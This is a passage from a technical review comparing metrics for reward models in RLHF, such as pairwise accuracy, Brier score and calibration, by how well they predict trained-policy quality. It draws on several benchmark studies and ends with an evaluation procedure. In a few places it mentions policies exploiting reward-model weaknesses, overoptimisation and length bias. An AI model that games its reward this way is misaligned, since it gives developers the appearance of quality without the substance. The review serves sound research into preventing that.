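None of these papers appears to compare a reward model trained on policy regret with one trained by cross-entropy on the same human comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues come closest, but because their weights are nearly equal, the effect of the loss itself remains untested.

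## Which metrics predict the policy that results

Most developers choose among finished reward models instead of training new ones with different losses. Training a policy on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so they need a metric that predicts which reward model would produce the best policy. Since 2024, several studies have tested such metrics by training policies on multiple reward models and comparing the results.

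### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the first large test with human judges. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. The first contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. Gui and colleagues later reused this second part to study best-of-N.

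Frick and colleagues then used nine popular reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They sampled 16 responses from it for each of 8,000 prompts. The response each reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one at a random rank became the rejected response. They trained the nine policies with DPO, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The policies scored between 1172 and 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine policies did not improve on it.

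The table gives the correlation between each metric and the policies' Arena scores, calculated here from the published results. A positive number means that better values of the metric went with higher Arena scores.

| Metric of the reward model | Correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of right and wrong mathematics answers | 0.75 |
| Accuracy on human preferences | 0.71 |
| Average accuracy on all five tests with checkable answers | 0.60 |
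| Match with the win rates between 20 language models | 0.33 |
| Brier score for the ranking of the 20 language models | 0.06 |
| Rank correlation with the true order of the 20 language models | −0.05 |

Pairwise accuracy was the best predictor of policy quality, while the ability to rank whole language models did not predict it. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models better than the other eight reward models did, yet had the lowest accuracy on single comparisons, 56.6%. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so a reward model's mistakes on individual responses can cancel out in the ranking, but not in the same way during training, when the reward model must distinguish between several responses to the same prompt.

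The Brier score in this table measures how well a reward model predicts which of two language models ranks higher overall, not how accurate its probability for a single preference is, so it doesn't test proper scoring for preference models. The training data also depended only on how each reward model ordered the 16 responses, so more accurate probabilities could not have improved the policy unless they changed that order. For example, doubling all of a reward model's scores would have produced the same policy.

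Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the quality of the resulting policy better than its average score did. They put the scores for six categories of prompt, such as coding, mathematics and easy questions, on a common scale and combined them in different ways. For nearly every metric, the correlation with policy quality rose as they gave more weight to the lowest scores, and for accuracy it peaked at 0.80. They suggest that this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

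A reward model can raise its accuracy on human preferences by favouring longer answers. A trivial baseline that does so agreed with 59.8% of the votes, beating three of the nine reward models, though it was right only 6.1% of the time when the shorter answer had won. The voters who judged the policies also favoured longer answers, which may raise the metric's correlation with the policies' Arena scores. After Frick and colleagues adjusted those scores for style, human-preference accuracy predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

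### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which most of the tests require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on these tasks.

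This is strong evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N performance, at least with a small $N$ and a fairly weak language model. Malik and colleagues drew the responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model without preference training, because stronger models answered so many questions correctly in all 16 attempts that the reward model's choice often didn't matter.

They also trained that model with PPO on 17 reward models. Nine of these were decent reward models that, like the policy, started from a Tulu model, and their training data included the prompts used for PPO. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. Above a modest level, higher reward model accuracy did not improve the policies further.

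Three other reward models, which started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and selected the best responses in best-of-16, but their policies reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Two more started from Tulu but had trained only on a different preference dataset, and their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap for the Llama-based models. PPO responds to the size of reward differences and best-of-N does not, so a difference in scale could be part of the explanation, but these runs don't isolate a cause. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model.

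The last three reward models were bad on purpose, because Malik and colleagues had trained them on data with reversed preferences. They have an enormous effect on the correlations, again calculated here from the published scores:

| Reward models included | Benchmark score and best-of-16 | Benchmark score and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
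| Only the nine decent ones with the same origin | 0.72 | −0.26 |

Among reward models that a developer might actually consider, accuracy was negatively related to PPO results, mainly because of the Llama-based models. The first row alone would suggest that accuracy predicts those results fairly well. *WorldArena 2.0*, a 2026 robotics benchmark, warns that adding a few extreme baselines can strengthen a correlation in the same way.

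Using a different benchmark would hardly have helped. The 17 reward models' scores on *RewardBench 2*, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations had pairwise correlations of 0.89 to 0.98.

### A metric that uses reward gaps

One part of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, the "Ties" category, takes the size of reward gaps into account. Its 102 questions each have several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

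This score penalises a reward model that scores "red" far above "green", which could make a policy less varied for no good reason. It depends only on the relative gaps between rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten leaves it unchanged, even though that would greatly strengthen optimisation under a fixed KL penalty. It also does not test predicted probabilities.

Little evidence so far suggests that a higher Ties score predicts a better policy. The Ties score was less closely related to best-of-16 results than most other categories were, which is unsurprising because none of the seven tasks rewards fairness between equally good answers. In the PPO runs, one Tulu-based reward model with a Ties score of 31.1 produced a policy that scored 60.2, while another with a Ties score of 62.8 produced one that scored 59.8. The nine evaluation tasks didn't measure variety, so they could have missed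 the main benefit of a high Ties score.

### Later tests of accuracy

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model's accuracy on one user's preferences predicts how well the resulting policy serves that user. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs of responses of similar general quality, but only the chosen response in each pair meets the user's personal criteria. Ma, Gao and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 and for PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, and a larger Qwen model judged the results.

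Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier personalised benchmarks, but with only six reward models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy but produced the second-best results in both settings. Without it, the PPO correlation would be 0.90.

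Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on about a thousand pairs per topic, and conclude that the rankings are robust. The accuracies are precise, but the uncertainty in the correlation comes mostly from having only six reward models, and more test pairs would not reduce it. The PPO runs were also unstable, perhaps because they had no KL penalty. One policy satisfied 36% of the criteria for lifestyle questions, up from about 15% for the untrained model, but only 2% for questions about society, down from about 14%.

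Shang and colleagues test PPO-like training more broadly, with 156 runs in all. Besides correlations, they report how much of the best attainable improvement a developer loses by choosing the reward model that a metric ranks first. This measure is closer than a correlation to the decision a developer faces, which is to pick one good reward model, however the metric orders the bad ones.

By this measure too, their version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors usually did better than ordinary accuracy. They also tried giving each comparison more weight if the starting policy was more likely to produce its responses, but this did not help consistently. This is one of the few tests of a reweighted metric against trained policies. However, the weights favour the starting policy's typical responses, so it does not test weighting the high-reward tail.

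For reward models that write out a judgement, the reasons may predict policy quality better than the verdict does. *R-Align* found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the trained policies. A score that also counts the written reasons had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. A verdict can be right for a bad reason, such as length, which would then make the policy worse on other prompts. The score doesn't apply to ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

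### Proper scores beside trained policies

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a study from the company FuturixAI, comes closest to evaluating rewards with proper scoring rules and then training a policy on them. It compares two ways of getting the probability that an answer is correct from the same 27-billion-parameter language model: reading the model's ordinary next-token probabilities, and adding an output layer that the company trained for making decisions. The researchers then used each reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on mathematics problems with GRPO. The first three rows of the table describe the rewards on the 25,600 responses that the policy produced during its training, and the last row gives the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 afterwards.

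| Measure | Decision layer | Next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Chance of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy of the trained policy | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The untrained policy scored 72.2%, training on random rewards gave 72.8%, and training on the true answers gave 76.9%. Both learned rewards clearly worked. The 1.3-point difference between them has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 and comes from one run each. Evaluating a single checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart. Even a clear difference would not have shown which metric best predicts the resulting policy, because all three metrics rank the same reward higher.

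Calibration error may also matter less here than it appears to in the table. The reward based on next-token probabilities was too low by about 0.11 on average. If all responses to a prompt share part of this error, that part has no effect on training, because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward.

Another experiment used only hard problems, with a reward that also gave partial credit for correct steps. The predicted probabilities of a correct answer were now too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as when the reward used the true answers. The policy scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the true answers. This fits the idea that smaller reward gaps slow training, but the difference in scores is again within the noise.

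The choice of test data can reverse a comparison by Brier score, just as it can for accuracy. After each method was calibrated on 100 labels, the decision layer scored better than a standard reward model on the responses from Preference Proxy Evaluations, 0.184 against 0.217. On RM-Bench, the standard reward model scored better, 0.079 against 0.160. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained no policy on the standard reward model, so there is no way to check which test set better predicted policy quality.

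Calibration error predicted policy quality poorly in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but it is not a proper score, so the result does not settle how well proper scores predict policy quality. None of these studies compares cross-entropy, the Brier score on single preferences and a tail-weighted score with accuracy on the same set of trained policies.

### How far to trust these correlations

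The main limitation of these studies is the number of reward models. A correlation of 0.71 across nine reward models has a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.93. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, having so few reward models is a far bigger problem than noise in the votes, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Arena scores. Leaving out the two Athene reward models, which had the highest accuracy and the best policies, lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.28. The correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models is much more precise, with an interval from 0.82 to 0.91, but many of those models share training data or a starting point, so the true interval is wider.

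Comparing two metrics is harder still, because good reward models tend to do well on all of them. Thies and colleagues found that well-calibrated reward models were usually accurate too. If one metric has a true correlation of 0.7 with policy quality, another has 0.5, and the two metrics have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, a study would need about 47 reward models, each with a trained policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No training experiment described here used nearly that many reward models with a single base policy.

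Testing many metrics on a few policies can also produce high correlations by chance. Frick and colleagues compared 74 combinations of metric and category with nine outcomes. If all 74 were independent and had no predictive value, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one reached a correlation of 0.8. The real metrics overlap heavily, which makes such a chance result less likely, but the metric with the highest correlation still needs to be tested on new reward models.

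Results from one training method may not hold for another. In the DPO experiment, all responses came from the original model before training began, so the policy could not find new responses that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues note that measures of overoptimisation, such as how far quality falls by the end of a best-of-N curve, could matter more for online methods like PPO. Razin and colleagues also proved that the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the base policy changes, and the runs with Llama-based reward models suggest that this happens in practice.

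Reporting only the best checkpoint can hide failures that a metric should predict. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from each reward model's runs, over a range of training settings. A reward model that leads to steady improvement can therefore get the same result as one that leads to a peak and then a collapse. This may be one reason the nine decent reward models looked so similar. Using the best checkpoint is reasonable for a developer who can measure true quality throughout training, but one who trains for a fixed number of steps would see larger differences between reward models.

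### Comparing metrics on a pool of responses

A developer can simulate optimisation on a fixed pool of labelled responses to compare metrics without training dozens of policies. The following procedure combines methods from earlier sections and the studies above.

1. Choose several hundred prompts that resemble the planned training prompts, and draw at least 64 responses to each from the base policy. The public pool from Preference Proxy Evaluations, with 32 responses per prompt, is enough for a first attempt with a small $N$.

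2. Obtain a true reward for every response, from an automatic check where one exists and otherwise from a trusted stronger judge. Collect several human votes on a sample of pairs, both to check the judge and to calculate proper scores. Include pairs that set a reward model's highest-scoring responses against ordinary ones.

3. Score all responses with every candidate reward model. Twenty candidates with different starting points and training data are more informative than twenty versions of one recipe. Leave out deliberately bad ones.

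4. Split the prompts in half. On the first half, calculate ranking accuracy, cross-entropy and the Brier score on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Add a weighted version of each, with weights from a separate, frozen reward model, as well as the tail excess and the reward variance. Calculate cross-entropy and the Brier score twice, once with the original scores and once after fitting a single temperature to each reward model on separate labels. The difference between the two shows how much of a bad result comes from the overall scale of the scores.

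5. On the second half, calculate what each reward model would achieve. For best-of-N, sort the $M$ responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest, and let $r^*_{(i)}$ be the true reward of the $i$-th. The average true reward of the winner, over all possible samples of $N$ responses from the pool, is
$$\sum_{i=N}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\; r^*_{(i)}.$$
For the KL penalty, average the true rewards with weights proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$.

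6. For each metric, find the reward model that it ranks first and calculate how much true reward the developer would lose by choosing it instead of the best candidate. Repeat this on random resamples of both the prompts and the reward models, and again with each reward model left out in turn. If one omission changes which metric wins, the comparison has not settled anything.

7. Train policies on a few reward models about which the metrics disagree most. Fix the number of steps, the KL penalty and the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, and run each at least three times.

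The size of the pool limits how much optimisation step 5 can simulate. With 32 responses and $N=16$, the top-scoring response gets half the weight. Under a KL penalty, if scores are normally distributed, a divergence of $d$ nats reduces the effective number of responses by a factor of about $e^{2d}$. For a pool of 64, that leaves about nine effective responses at 1 nat and one at 2 nats. A trained policy can also produce responses that the base policy almost never would, so a metric that performs best on the pool still has to pass the last step.
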